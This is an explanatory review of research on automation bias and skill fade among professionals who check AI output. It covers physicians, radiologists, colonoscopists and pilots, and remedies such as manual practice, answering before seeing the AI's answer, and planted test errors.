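*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports an experiment that Qazi and colleagues ran in the summer of 2025 with 44 physicians in Pakistan. All of them had completed a 20-hour course on AI that included critical evaluation of its output. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from GPT-4o along with conventional resources. Half of them, chosen at random, got the original recommendations. For the other half, the researchers had inserted serious errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

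Graders who didn't know which group a physician was in scored the reasoning. Physicians given the unaltered advice averaged 84.9%, and those given the flawed advice averaged 73.3%. After adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. The physicians' top diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases with the unaltered advice and 76.1% with the flawed advice.

These averages cover all six cases, but only three contained errors. If the errors didn't affect scores on the other three, the loss on the cases with errors was about twice as large, or roughly 28 points in the reasoning score.

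The physicians chose whether to use the AI, which makes this the experiment closest to job crafting. NEJM Clinician reports that about 70% of each group consulted it. Freedom to ignore the AI and training to doubt it did not protect them from its errors. But every participant had taken the course, as Sánchez points out, so untrained physicians might have done even worse.

Like the radiologists, these physicians had no comparison group working without AI. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* helps fill this gap by citing a simulated study of 223 health professionals in which wrong AI advice lowered accuracy significantly below baseline.

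### Less looking and anchoring

A reviewer can miss an error by not looking where it is, or by looking there and drawing the wrong conclusion. Eye tracking gives some idea of how much each contributes.

In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) recorded the eye movements of ten breast-screening readers in Britain's National Health Service, who had a median of 14 years' experience. The readers interpreted 60 cases without AI, then the same cases six weeks later with a commercial AI system that marked suspicious areas. The researchers had deliberately included 14 cancers that the AI missed and 14 healthy cases that it flagged.

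On the cancers the AI had missed, median sensitivity (the share of cancers a reader finds) fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. Readers also looked at about 6% fewer points per second (0.44 instead of 0.47), but sensitivity fell by almost half, so less looking probably explains only part of the loss. Some readers may well have looked straight at a cancer and dismissed it because the AI had not marked it.

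The AI's false alarms did not mislead readers in the same way. Readers correctly cleared 39% of the healthy cases it had flagged, up from 21% without AI. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* shows one such case, in which six of the ten readers marked a suspicious area without AI but only two did so with it. The AI had placed three marks on it, but the highest suspicion score was only 35%, which may have reassured them.

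Both changes mean that readers called back fewer women in the second round. Everyone used the AI in that round, so a general reluctance to call women back could also explain some of the missed cancers. With ten readers and so many AI errors, the exact size of the effect is uncertain.

AI can also help people look in the right places. Hall (2025) reports on a study in which AI support led 12 radiologists reading 150 mammograms to look longer at the areas containing lesions. A combined measure of accuracy rose by 4%, although sensitivity, specificity and reading time did not change. Marks seem to draw attention, which helps if the AI has marked the cancer. In the British study, readers spent a median of 34 seconds on cases with four or more marks and 25 seconds on cases with none, which left less time to find a cancer the AI had not marked.

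A person who starts from the AI's answer and adjusts it may stop too close to that answer, an effect called anchoring. Inexperienced radiologists in the study by Dratsch and colleagues followed the AI especially often when it suggested a category that was too high. Human-AI Coevolution, a website that summarizes research on people and AI, describes another experiment in which six breast radiologists read 200 mammograms. In the cases where the researchers had made the AI's answer wrong, they found anchoring in 33.9% and automation bias in 36.1%.

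AI can also lead people away from a correct answer they have already reached. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* reports a suggestion that older computer-aided detection disappointed partly because its marks led radiologists to second-guess correct first readings. People usually blame poor technology for the disappointing results, but if second-guessing also contributed, better technology will not fix the whole problem.

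### When errors are rare

People are also worse at finding things that rarely appear. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had volunteers search cluttered images for a target. The volunteers missed about 7% of targets when half of the images contained one, but about 30% when only one image in a hundred did. People who rarely find anything learn to stop searching sooner.

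Medical experiments tend to make errors more common than they are in practice, because researchers need enough of them to count. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening* (Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand, 2024) used equal numbers of cancers and healthy cases. In real screening, radiologists find cancer in about five or six of every thousand women, and cancers that the AI misses are rarer still. In the eye-tracking study, the AI was wrong in 28 of 60 cases.

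Sánchez rightly treats such high error rates as a reason not to apply the results directly to clinics. If errors were rare, the same people might catch a smaller share of them. Frequent errors give people practice at finding them and a reason to distrust the AI, and the recruiters with the weaker AI apparently did distrust it. The paid testers of Claude Code, who each faced only one dangerous command, caught it 13.6% of the time. However, a radiologist with a real patient has far more reason to be careful than a volunteer.

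Fewer errors can get through even when a reviewer's catch rate falls. Suppose an AI makes 100 errors in 1,000 reports and a reviewer catches 80 of them. A new version makes only ten errors, and the reviewer, who now rarely finds anything, catches five. Her catch rate has dropped from 80% to 50%, but she misses five errors instead of 20, so her employer is right to prefer the new version.

A sudden drop in the AI's accuracy is dangerous, for example when an update or an unfamiliar kind of case brings back the old error rate. If the reviewer still catches only half the errors, she will miss 50 where she once missed 20. She might become more alert, but only after finding the first few. A good AI's remaining errors may also be harder to spot than the ones its developers have already removed, and practice on easier errors would not help her much with these.

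### Does expertise protect people?

The case for letting skilled workers design their own checks depends on their skill protecting them from bad advice, which it does to some extent.

*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* reports an experiment in which nine readers examined 20 brain scans with and without AI. In some of the scans, the AI marked a harmless vessel as an aneurysm. Inexperienced readers rated 63% of those scans as unremarkable without AI and 23% with it. That share fell from 60% to 47% among moderately experienced readers and stayed at 63% among very experienced readers.

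Junior doctors show a similar pattern. In a simulation in *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, misleading AI output nearly halved early-stage radiology residents' accuracy on cancers, while the accuracy of advanced residents who had completed a breast imaging rotation held steady. In Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, explanations from a language model raised laypeople's diagnostic accuracy by about 13% when the AI was right and lowered it by about 21% when it was wrong. Physicians' accuracy held steady even when bad advice came with convincing explanations.

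Yet the very experienced radiologists in the study by Dratsch and colleagues missed more than half of the errors, and the British readers did badly despite their long careers. The kind of error may explain this. An expert who sees a false mark on a scan can inspect that spot and recognize a normal vessel. If the AI leaves a cancer unmarked, she must search the whole image as if she had no AI. Fact-checkers have the same problem when ChatGPT leaves a story out of their summary.

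This explanation fits the aneurysm readers, who resisted false marks, and the British readers, who handled false marks better than missed cancers. It doesn't fit the wrong BI-RADS categories, which were in plain view but still misled experienced radiologists, perhaps because choosing between categories takes more judgment than recognizing a normal vessel.

Expertise can also lead people to reject correct AI advice. The perfect AI raised the accuracy of inexperienced recruiters by about 17 percentage points, but that of experienced recruiters by only 11, because experienced recruiters were more inclined to follow their own judgment. With the weaker AI, they did somewhat better than the others. (Dell'Acqua relied on recruiters' own reports of whether they were experienced.) Medical Economics describes the same tendency among physicians and other highly trained experts, who are especially likely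 to override an algorithm even after being told it is more accurate. An expert's objections deserve more weight than a novice's, but an employer can't assume that each one identifies an AI error.

This makes expertise an unreliable basis for checks that workers design themselves. A worker is an expert in only part of her job and, like the writers surveyed by Varanasi and colleagues, may rely on AI most in the other parts. In those parts, she may catch only about one error in five, as the inexperienced radiologists did.

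### More cancers found with less reading

The strongest evidence for handing work to AI comes from MASAI, a Swedish trial of breast screening. It randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard reading, in which two radiologists examine every mammogram, or to reading with AI support. In the AI group, one radiologist read most mammograms, and two read those the AI rated highest risk.

According to Sánchez, radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 5.0 without it, and their reading work fell by 44% with AI. Cancers that surfaced between screening rounds were no more common with AI, at 1.55 per 1,000 women compared with 1.76. Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without, and specificity, the share of healthy women correctly cleared, was 98.5% in both groups. The trial did not measure deaths from breast cancer or how often screening found cancers that would never have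 caused harm.

This is much better evidence about patients than any of the experiments with planted errors, because it comes from real screening, with real consequences, and on a much larger scale than a study of 27 radiologists. A hospital that refused such a system because radiologists might become complacent would probably find fewer cancers.

Radiologists who find more cancers with AI may still be bad at catching its mistakes. In an invented example with 100 cancers, radiologists working alone find 74 and the AI marks 75. With the AI's help, the radiologists confirm all 75 and find five of the 25 it missed, for a total of 80. Working alone, they would have found ten of those 25. They find six more cancers overall, but their catch rate on the AI's misses falls from 40% to 20%. Researchers can detect that drop only by separately counting the cancers the AI missed.

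By contrast, the recruiters with the 85% AI seem to have caught about half of its errors, but they did worse than the AI alone because they also rejected so much good advice. A team's results depend on how good the AI is, how many of its errors the person catches and how many of its correct answers the person rejects. A hospital can be satisfied with the team's overall results as long as the AI keeps performing well. If the hospital needs radiologists to guard against the AI getting worse, it has to measure directly how many of the AI's errors they catch.

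### What carries over to self-designed roles

In terms of the earlier formula, these experiments measure the chance that a person notices an error and acts on it. They provide almost no evidence about which work people choose to review, because the researchers showed participants every case. A worker who designs her own role can stop opening some cases. If she caught 45% of the errors in the cases she opened, like the very experienced radiologists, but half of all errors were in cases she never opened, she would catch about 23% of them overall.

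Workers also lack some of the help that participants received. The recruiters knew how accurate their AI was and learned after each practice decision whether they were right. An analyst who approves an AI's forecast may wait a year to find out, if anyone checks. But she has advantages over the participants, such as knowing the client and being able to call a colleague about an odd figure. None of these experiments tested how much that kind of knowledge helps.

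The finding most likely to carry over is about the effort needed to check AI output. Sánchez suggests that AI helped in mammography because it pointed to a specific area, which a radiologist could check by looking. A diagnosis written in fluent prose takes about as much reasoning to check as to make. In a 2024 trial that Sánchez reviews, 50 physicians worked through difficult written cases with or without GPT-4. Their median scores were 76% with it and 74% without, a difference that could easily be due to chance, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The physicians may have gained so little from GPT-4 because they couldn't tell when to believe it. The trial did not test that explanation, but *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* also reports that people defer to AI more when its output is harder to verify.

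The kind of answer a worker gets from an AI may matter more than how much she delegates. If a lawyer asks an AI to mark the clauses in a contract that depart from the firm's template, she can read each marked clause in a minute, but she will miss any that the AI fails to mark. If she asks whether the contract is safe to sign, she gets a confident paragraph that she can check only by reading the contract. Both requests are ordinary job crafting, but the second saves more time even though its answer is harder to check.

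All of these experiments were also short. The participants arrived with skills they had built over years, mostly without AI, and the researchers measured how well they used those skills on a given day. Someone who has worked for several years in a role she designed around AI may no longer have the same skills.

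## Whether skills fade when AI does the work

People lose skills they stop using, and they lose accuracy faster than speed. *Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025) combined 457 reports on people who were tested after a period without using a skill they had learned. For each month without use, accuracy fell by about 0.08 standard deviations and speed by about 0.06. Over a year, accuracy would fall by nearly one standard deviation, enough to take an average performer down to about the level of the weakest sixth of the group. People lost half the accuracy they had gained in training after about six and a half months, and half the speed after about 13 months. Someone who returns to a task after half a year may therefore work at close to the old pace but make more mistakes, which is bad for oversight because colleagues notice slowness more easily than errors.

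*A Meta-Analytic Investigation of Procedural Skill Retention and Decay* (Tatel, 2023), the dissertation behind the meta-analysis, cites a drastic case of skill loss in which only 5% of medical students could pass a test of first aid and basic life support two years after qualifying.

These estimates cover only skills that involve movement, such as inserting a breathing tube. Most office work involves little movement, and the skills it uses may fade more. Another meta-analysis, *Factors Influencing Knowledge and Skill Decay in Organizational Training*, found the greatest losses in tasks with moderate mental demands and hardly any physical ones, and the smallest in tasks that were physically demanding but needed little thought. Skill also faded more in tasks with a fixed sequence and a definite end than in open-ended ones. An accountant who stops doing the month-end closing would therefore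 probably forget its steps sooner than how to handle a difficult client.

The people in this research had mostly stopped using the skill or used it only now and then. A worker who delegates a task to AI still sees that task every day and may check the results, but it is unclear whether this is enough to maintain the skill.

### Airline pilots without their automation

Airline pilots have supervised automatic systems for decades. *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) reports an experiment in which 16 working Boeing 747 pilots, with an average of nearly 18,000 flight hours, flew a simulator with and without the systems that normally help them. A 1971 experiment had already found that after four months without any flying, pilots' ability to read instruments and handle the controls held up well, but their mental arithmetic, memory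 for procedures and sense of the aircraft's position deteriorated.

The 747 pilots could still fly by hand, although only two of the 16 said they even sometimes practiced with all the automation off. Without automation, most of the pilots' errors were no more common than chance could explain. They had the most trouble when they broke off a landing and climbed away with the automation half on, steering by hand while a computer showed them where to steer and controlled the engines. They strayed from the assigned speed 38% of the time with that help, compared with 6% without it.

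Navigation without the flight computer went less well. All the pilots had trained on the older method, which uses radio beacons, but none still practiced it. Nearly all could tune the equipment and find the beacon, but in five of 32 cases they strayed from their assigned altitude, by an average of 4,686 feet. When they flew by hand along a route the computer was tracking, their altitude errors averaged less than 1,000 feet. The larger errors probably came from losing track of the assigned altitude rather than from mishandling the controls.

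Casner and colleagues also secretly switched off the system that warns pilots about faulty instruments, then introduced three faults. In one, the pilot's altimeter was wrong but the others in the cockpit were right, so the pilot could find the fault by comparing them. In another, every airspeed reading was wrong. This comes close to measuring a catch rate, because the pilot had to notice the problem without a warning. Pilots had more frequent and more serious problems with mental tasks, such as recognizing instrument faults and navigating, than with handling the aircraft.

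Casner told Inside Science that pilots flying without automation have to keep a mental picture of where they are and where they should be. "You have to build that picture, rely on it, and update it," he said.

During the flights, an experimenter asked the pilots about every two minutes what they were thinking about. Their thoughts had drifted away from the flight 20% of the time with the autopilot on and 7% of the time when they flew without help. Pilots whose minds wandered more with the automation on also tended to do worse on the mental tasks. Attentive supervision may therefore preserve these skills, but the study had only 16 pilots, and the less skilled ones may have been more prone to daydreaming. The researchers also had no earlier scores for the same pilots, so they could not measure how much skill each had lost.

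The results suggest that a supervisor most needs to practice estimating roughly what the answer should be. Airlines already expect pilots to make their own rough calculation when the flight computer picks a new point to start the descent. An analyst could probably let an AI write formulas and draw charts for years without much harm to her oversight, but if she also stops estimating what the forecast should show, she will have nothing to compare the AI's forecast with.

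### The Polish colonoscopy study

Colonoscopy is one of the few fields that routinely record how well people work without AI. A doctor called an endoscopist passes a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. An AI system can mark suspicious spots on the camera's video. Clinics track the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, because a higher rate is associated with better cancer prevention.

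*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) examines four Polish clinics that introduced such a system in late 2021. The clinics were in a trial that turned the AI on or off by date. The study compares colonoscopies from the three months before the AI arrived with those done on AI-free days in the three months after. It excludes the first 100 colonoscopies at each clinic after the AI arrived, to give doctors time to get used to it.

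Doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of patients before (226 of 795) and 22.4% afterward (145 of 648), a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). After adjustment for patients' age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were still 31% lower. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and averaged about 28 years of experience.

The doctors still found about as many advanced adenomas per colonoscopy as before, and slightly more cancers (eight instead of six). If they did miss more growths, these seem to have been mainly less serious ones.

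Skill fade is only one possible explanation. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening program on January 1, 2022, partway through the second period, so the clinics could take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of diagnostic colonoscopies, including those with AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. The additional patients may have had fewer adenomas.

The results from the days with AI fit this explanation. On those days, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, also below the original 28.4%. In a randomized trial, the same AI system had raised detection by about a fifth. If it had the same effect in Poland, the doctors would have found adenomas in about 21% of these patients without it, close to the 22.4% they found on AI-free days. By this estimate, detection fell because the patients had changed, not because the doctors had lost skill. But the figures would be the same if the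 doctors had begun to look less carefully both with and without AI.

Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, points out that the study did not report how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which strongly affects what they find. She also notes that it is unclear whether patients who had AI-free colonoscopies in the second period were chosen purely at random.

Another possibility is regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually good results to be followed by more ordinary ones. Detection fell at all four clinics, but it fell most at the two with the highest initial rates, by 8.4 and 12.1 points. Regression could explain why detection fell most at those two, but it would explain the overall decline only if the clinics as a group happened to have an unusually good three months before the AI arrived.

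Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) offer a more favorable interpretation in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, a letter about the study. They suggest that doctors may have reallocated their skill. With AI checking each frame, a doctor can concentrate on exposing hidden parts of the bowel and deciding which growths matter. This is plausible, but Budzyń's team did not measure how well doctors did either. In its reply to the letter, the team described its study as hypothesis-generating. Sánchez likewise ranks before-and-after studies of this kind below randomized trials, as signals that need testing.

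### Too fast for forgetting

The speed of the decline also makes skill fade a less likely explanation. In the second period, the 19 doctors performed an average of 39 AI-assisted colonoscopies each, plus any among the 100 per clinic that the researchers left out. They still did nearly half of their colonoscopies without AI. According to the meta-analysis, even newly trained people who stop practicing completely take over six months to lose half of their gains in accuracy. Doctors with decades of experience are unlikely to have forgotten how to recognize adenomas within three months while still looking for them unaided every week.

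The doctors may have been trying less hard. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors who get used to AI become less motivated, less focused and less responsible when they work without it. They cite an experiment in which doctors' eyes moved less during colonoscopy when AI was on. A doctor used to waiting for the AI's marks might keep looking in the same way when it is off.

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, an experiment from April 2026, also found that AI assistance made people less persistent and worse at working on their own. But a person who gives up sooner can do worse without having lost any skill.

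An employer who sees someone do badly without AI needs to know whether the person has lost skill or is making less effort. Effort can return the same day if the person has a reason to try, whereas a faded skill takes practice to rebuild. The employer can therefore offer a reward for accuracy and see whether performance recovers at once. Employers can also compare people who have used AI for different lengths of time, since skill fade should get worse over months.

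Less effort can still cause skills to fade. A worker who gives up on hard problems as soon as the AI is unavailable gets less practice at solving them. If she is still learning, she may never acquire the skill. The programmers learning a new library, for example, learned less about it when they had AI.

### Three years in Japan

Longer studies have not found the same decline. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) followed doctors at one Japanese center from January 2021 to December 2023. Half of the examination rooms had AI, so doctors continued to do some colonoscopies with it and some without. The researchers matched patients with similar characteristics, which left 2,356 in each group. *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026) gives the number of doctors as 53.

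Doctors who had found adenomas in at least 25% of patients before AI was introduced improved over the three years, even in the rooms without AI. Those with lower initial rates improved when they used AI but showed no significant change without it.

This is good evidence that regular use of AI need not erode a skill when people keep practicing it unaided. It does not show that the AI taught the doctors anything, because they all had access to it and three more years of experience might have improved their detection anyway. The study also left out patients whom novices had examined. An editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, calls the findings reassuring but mentions that developers of the AI system were on the research team.

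The layout of the rooms ensured that the Japanese doctors did some colonoscopies without AI, so they did not choose how much to practice. A worker who designs her own role has no such guarantee of practice unless she arranges it herself.

### Did doctors find fewer cancers with AI?

Henry and East (2026), in *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, read the Japanese data less favorably. Doctors in the rooms without AI detected significantly more large adenomas, high-grade adenomas (those closest to becoming cancer) and invasive cancers. Henry and East suggest that AI draws doctors' attention to trivial growths, so they overlook important ones.

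Okumura's team reports in *Reply to Henry and East* that doctors found 31 invasive cancers without AI and 16 with it, and 79 high-grade adenomas without AI and 72 with it. The two groups had the same number of patients, so the difference in high-grade adenomas is tiny. Yet the team reports it as 4.6% against 3.0%, a statistically significant gap. These percentages imply totals of about 1,700 and 2,400, so they are probably shares of all the growths found, not of patients. If AI helps doctors find more small growths, high-grade adenomas become a smaller share of the total even when doctors find just as many of them.

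The difference in cancers is harder to dismiss, but the cancers averaged 20.6 millimeters across, and doctors are unlikely to overlook something that large because of a few marks on the screen. Okumura's team thinks it more likely that the two groups of patients differed in ways the matching did not capture. The overall rate of advanced growths was 4.7% without AI and 4.1% with it, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

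Henry and East's argument is about what doctors overlook while the AI is on. If they are right, that is a reason to worry about attention, as in the experiments with mammograms, but not evidence that skills fade.

### After the AI was gone

The Norwegian trial *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) tested more directly whether any loss of skill lasts. Thirteen doctors performed colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it and after the researchers took it away. Mori had also worked on the Polish study. The table shows the share of 5,013 colonoscopies in which doctors found a growth of at least 5 millimeters.

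| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven with 100 to 1,000 earlier colonoscopies | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six with more than 1,000 | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

AI helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. After it was gone, neither group performed significantly better or worse than at the start. The less experienced doctors' figure was higher in the last phase, at 36.3%, but their patients in that phase were also older, and the difference almost disappeared after adjustment.

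Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish result may be a temporary effect. The Polish doctors switched between days with and without AI, whereas the Norwegians had stopped using it. A doctor who knows the AI will be available again tomorrow might look less carefully today than one who has to manage without it. This fits the explanation based on effort.

The two studies may also conflict less than they appear to. The experienced Norwegian doctors' results are statistically consistent with anything from a fall to about 23% to a rise to about 31%, so the trial could have missed a loss almost as large as the Polish one. The trial also excluded growths smaller than 5 millimeters, which may be the kind the Polish doctors were missing. And AI had not improved the experienced Norwegians' results, so they may have paid little attention to its marks and had little reason to become dependent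 on them.

The less experienced doctors' stable results are harder to interpret because these doctors were still learning. On average, about 17 months passed between their first and last phases. They might have improved more in that time without the AI, but the trial had no comparison group to test this.

The colonoscopy studies do not establish that experienced people lose their skills after a few months with AI. The Japanese and Norwegian results make a large and permanent loss less likely, at least for people who keep doing some of the work unaided. None of the studies followed people who went years without working unaided, as an analyst might if she delegated every first draft to AI.

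### An accounting firm that didn't notice

*The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (Rinta-Kahila and colleagues, 2023) is a case study of an accounting firm that relied on automation. Reliance on the software, complacency and weaker understanding of the work reinforced one another over time, and the loss of skill went unnoticed.

Such a circle could keep going. An accountant who trusts the software has less reason to work out how it reached a figure. As her understanding weakens, she becomes less able to check the next figure, so she has more reason to trust the software. Complacency also stops people from testing themselves, so they may not notice what they have lost.

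It's impossible to tell from one firm how common this is. But the firm had nothing like the Polish clinics' AI-free days to keep people in practice, and in that respect it is probably more typical of office work. A worker who redesigns her own job could enter the same circle even if her employer hasn't automated anything.

### Doing a task and judging the result

People can sometimes judge work they could not do themselves. An editor who could never write a novel may still see that its plot doesn't make sense. Tatel's dissertation treats the two abilities separately and does not count recognizing a correct performance as evidence that someone could produce it. If people always kept their judgment after losing the ability to do the work, that loss would matter much less for oversight.

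Whether doctors keep the ability to catch an AI's errors depends partly on the kind of error. As with the brain scans and mammograms, a doctor can check a false mark by looking at it, but she has to find a missed adenoma unaided. Her performance without AI is therefore a fairly direct measure of her ability to catch the AI's omissions. If the Polish doctors really became worse at detecting adenomas on their own, they probably also became worse at finding the ones the AI missed, but they may have been just as good as before at dismissing its false marks.

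The size of the error matters too. An accountant who no longer remembers how to calculate depreciation would still question a total ten times higher than last year's, but she would probably accept a plausible total that the software calculated by the wrong method, because she would need to know how to do the calculation to see the mistake.

The pilots, by contrast, could still fly the aircraft by hand but were less reliable at the mental work needed to notice that something was wrong. An airline that tested only their handling of the controls would have judged them fit to supervise the automation. An employer could make the same mistake by asking an analyst to build a small spreadsheet without AI when she has lost her sense of which assumptions are reasonable.

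None of these studies measured both abilities in the same people before and after they began to use AI. How long judgment outlasts the ability to do the work is therefore still unknown, and it probably varies by task.

### Who would notice

People who stop doing something often know that they are out of practice. Tatel cites research on military physicians who returned from deployment with little confidence in their ability to perform procedures they had seldom done while away. A worker who uses AI has no such warning, because she handles the same kind of case every day and the results look good. Most of the Dutch professionals felt that their skills were intact, but that feeling is weak evidence that they were.

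Her own results would not help her much either. The average doctor in the Polish study found adenomas in about 12 of 42 patients before clinics introduced AI and in fewer than 8 of 34 on AI-free days afterward. For a single doctor, that drop might well have been luck. To have an 80% chance of detecting a drop of that size in one doctor's results, a clinic would need about 820 colonoscopies from before the change and 820 from after it. Fortune (2025) reported that the results surprised even Romańczyk, who helped lead the study and whose own clinic took part.

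Managers could easily draw the wrong conclusion from the figures they have. A manager at one of the Polish clinics who compared days with and without AI might have seen something like the overall rates, 25.3% with AI and 22.4% without it, and concluded that the AI was a success. The manager would have needed records from before the AI arrived to see that both rates were lower than the old one.

AI can hide both the loss of a skill and the failure to learn it in the first place. *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels* (Calafiore, 2026) reports on a study of over 334,000 colonoscopies at US veterans' clinics. Detection rose from 50.7% to 54.9% at clinics that introduced AI and fell slightly at those that did not. An accompanying editorial warned that trainees could come to depend on AI, and that it could conceal their lack of skill until they had to work without it. A supervisor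 who looked only at a trainee's AI-assisted results would think the trainee was competent.

Colonoscopy clinics could at least look for a decline in skill, because they had counted adenomas for years and knew when they introduced the AI. When an analyst gradually hands her forecasts over to a chatbot, nobody records the date, and her employer may have no earlier measure of how well she worked without it.

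## Which arrangements keep workers able to catch errors

A worker who wants to stay in practice can do some of her tasks without AI, as one clinician did by making at least one treatment plan a week by hand. Other remedies, such as hidden tests with known errors, need help from an employer or at least a willing colleague. Some of these remedies restore attention rather than skill. Most of the evidence comes from flight simulators, clinics and airports, and very little comes from offices.

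### Ten minutes of manual work

In *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems* (1996), Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy had people fly a simulator for three half-hour sessions. Participants steered and managed the fuel while an automated system handled the engines, and they were supposed to notice when it failed. For the first 40 minutes they caught few of its failures. Some then did the engine task themselves for ten minutes, and they detected significantly more failures after the automation took over again.

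In one version everyone got the task back, and in another only the people who had been missing too many failures did. Both versions worked. The selective version requires less manual work, but someone has to know how many failures each person has missed. This is easy to track in a simulator but hard to measure in an office.

People don't forget how to read an engine gauge in 40 minutes, so the manual work probably revived their attention rather than a lost skill. Renewed attention would help Carla, who can do the work but trusts AI drafts too much, more than Anna, who has forgotten how to do it. Regular manual work may also maintain skill. *Triggering adaptive automation in naval command and control* cites studies in which shifting tasks between person and machine maintained skills, and the Japanese doctors who regularly worked in rooms without AI did not get worse.

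The manual work took ten of the 90 minutes, or about 11%. The experiment doesn't show whether less would have been enough, or whether the benefit lasted beyond the remaining 40 minutes or so.

A worker can adopt this remedy alone, but she produces less on the days she practices and looks slower than a colleague who never does. An employer can remove that disadvantage by counting practice as part of the job.

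### Hand-flying as part of the job

In 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration issued a safety alert encouraging airlines to have pilots fly by hand when conditions are suitable. It warned that constant use of automatic flight systems could weaken pilots' ability to recover an aircraft quickly. US rules also require airline pilots to practice in simulators, where they must fly departures and arrivals manually and fly without reliable airspeed readings.

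Pilots do not seem to practice enough when practice is optional. Few of the Boeing 747 pilots described earlier practiced much without automation. What they practice also matters, because those pilots had more trouble with mental tasks than with handling the aircraft. If an airline only has pilots steer by hand while the computer still shows them where to go, they are practicing the skill that lasts best. The airspeed exercise is more useful for oversight because pilots have to work out what the aircraft is doing when the instruments are wrong.

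The agency based its alert on flight data, incidents and accidents, which showed an increase in handling errors. It had no trial comparing airlines that required practice with airlines that didn't. Simulators and instructors are also expensive. An accounting firm could give its staff similar practice far more cheaply by having them close one month's books by hand each year.

### Answering before the AI does

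A worker can also write down her own answer before looking at the AI's. This keeps her from anchoring on the AI's answer and gives her something to compare it with.

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three designs meant to make people think before accepting AI advice. Their 199 participants chose ingredients to cut the carbohydrates in a meal, with help from a simulated AI that was sometimes wrong. People followed wrong advice less often under these designs than when the AI showed its answer with an explanation. They also tended to dislike the designs that worked best, so workers may not choose them voluntarily.

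The evidence from professionals is less encouraging. In *Who Goes First?* (2022), Fogliato and colleagues had 19 veterinary radiologists read X-rays with an AI. Those who recorded a provisional answer before seeing the AI's advice were less likely to agree with it, whether it was right or wrong. They were also less likely to ask for a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with the AI. Committing to an answer seems to have made them more attached to it. That helps people resist the AI's errors but also leads them to reject some of its good advice, so the method suits experts better than novices, whose first answers are more often wrong.

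Recording an answer first did not slow the radiologists, but an analyst who built a whole forecast before opening the AI's version would lose most of the time she hoped to save. She could instead spend five minutes writing down the growth rate she expects and the two assumptions that matter most. This wouldn't reveal every error, but it would give her a reason to investigate if the AI's growth rate was twice hers.

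Making an estimate before reading the AI's draft is the easiest of these remedies for a worker to adopt without permission. It is also easy to abandon, because nobody else can tell whether she made her estimate first. An employer can enforce the order by having the software hide the AI's answer until she has entered her own.

### Making people accountable for accuracy

Skitka's *Automation*, a report for NASA, describes an experiment that shows how badly people can monitor an aid they know to be imperfect. Eighty students each had to respond to 100 events in a simulated flying task. Half of them had an automated aid that announced events and recommended actions. The aid failed to announce six events, and students with it missed an average of 2.44 of these, compared with 0.18 for students without it. On six other occasions it recommended the wrong action, and students followed it 3.92 times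 on average, although they knew that their gauges were always right. Students with the aid still did better overall, with about 89 correct responses compared with 84.

In a later experiment, reported in *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick told students they would be accountable for particular parts of their performance. Those accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions showed less automation bias. An employer who holds staff accountable for speed should not expect the same benefit.

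It may be harder to get this result from professionals. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, in *Automation Bias*, tried to make airline pilots feel accountable, but this did not significantly change their performance. Perhaps professionals already feel as accountable as an experimenter can make them, whereas students in a laboratory have little at stake. Pilots who already felt accountable for how they worked with the automation did double-check it more and make fewer errors, but they may have been more careful people. Wilkins, in a thesis on accountability, notes that most research on the subject concerns dealings between people and that surprisingly little covers automation.

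Holding workers accountable for errors works only if somebody discovers the errors. If a firm learns of a bad forecast only when a client complains a year later, telling the analyst that she is responsible for it will have little effect on how she works today. Employers also have to count false alarms, or staff may protect themselves by rejecting anything unusual.

Adding a second reviewer is a common alternative. Skitka's team also tested this and reported in 2000 that pairs missed as many problems as people working alone. But the pairs worked together on the same task, so this is weaker evidence about two people who check a document separately. The team found that training about automation bias reduced the number of wrong recommendations people followed, but not the number of unannounced events they missed, which fits the evidence from radiology that omissions are especially hard to catch.

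### Planted errors

None of these arrangements measures how many errors people catch. Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues describe how airports measure security officers' detection performance directly, using a method called threat image projection. Software occasionally projects a prerecorded image of a weapon or bomb into the X-ray of a real passenger's bag and records whether the officer reports it. The idea is older than airport screening, and Schwaninger and Wales, in *One Year Later*, trace it to a 1964 remark by the psychologist Donald Broadbent about radar monitors and industrial inspectors.

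Planted threats can also help officers stay alert by giving them something to find, since an officer may never see a real bomb.

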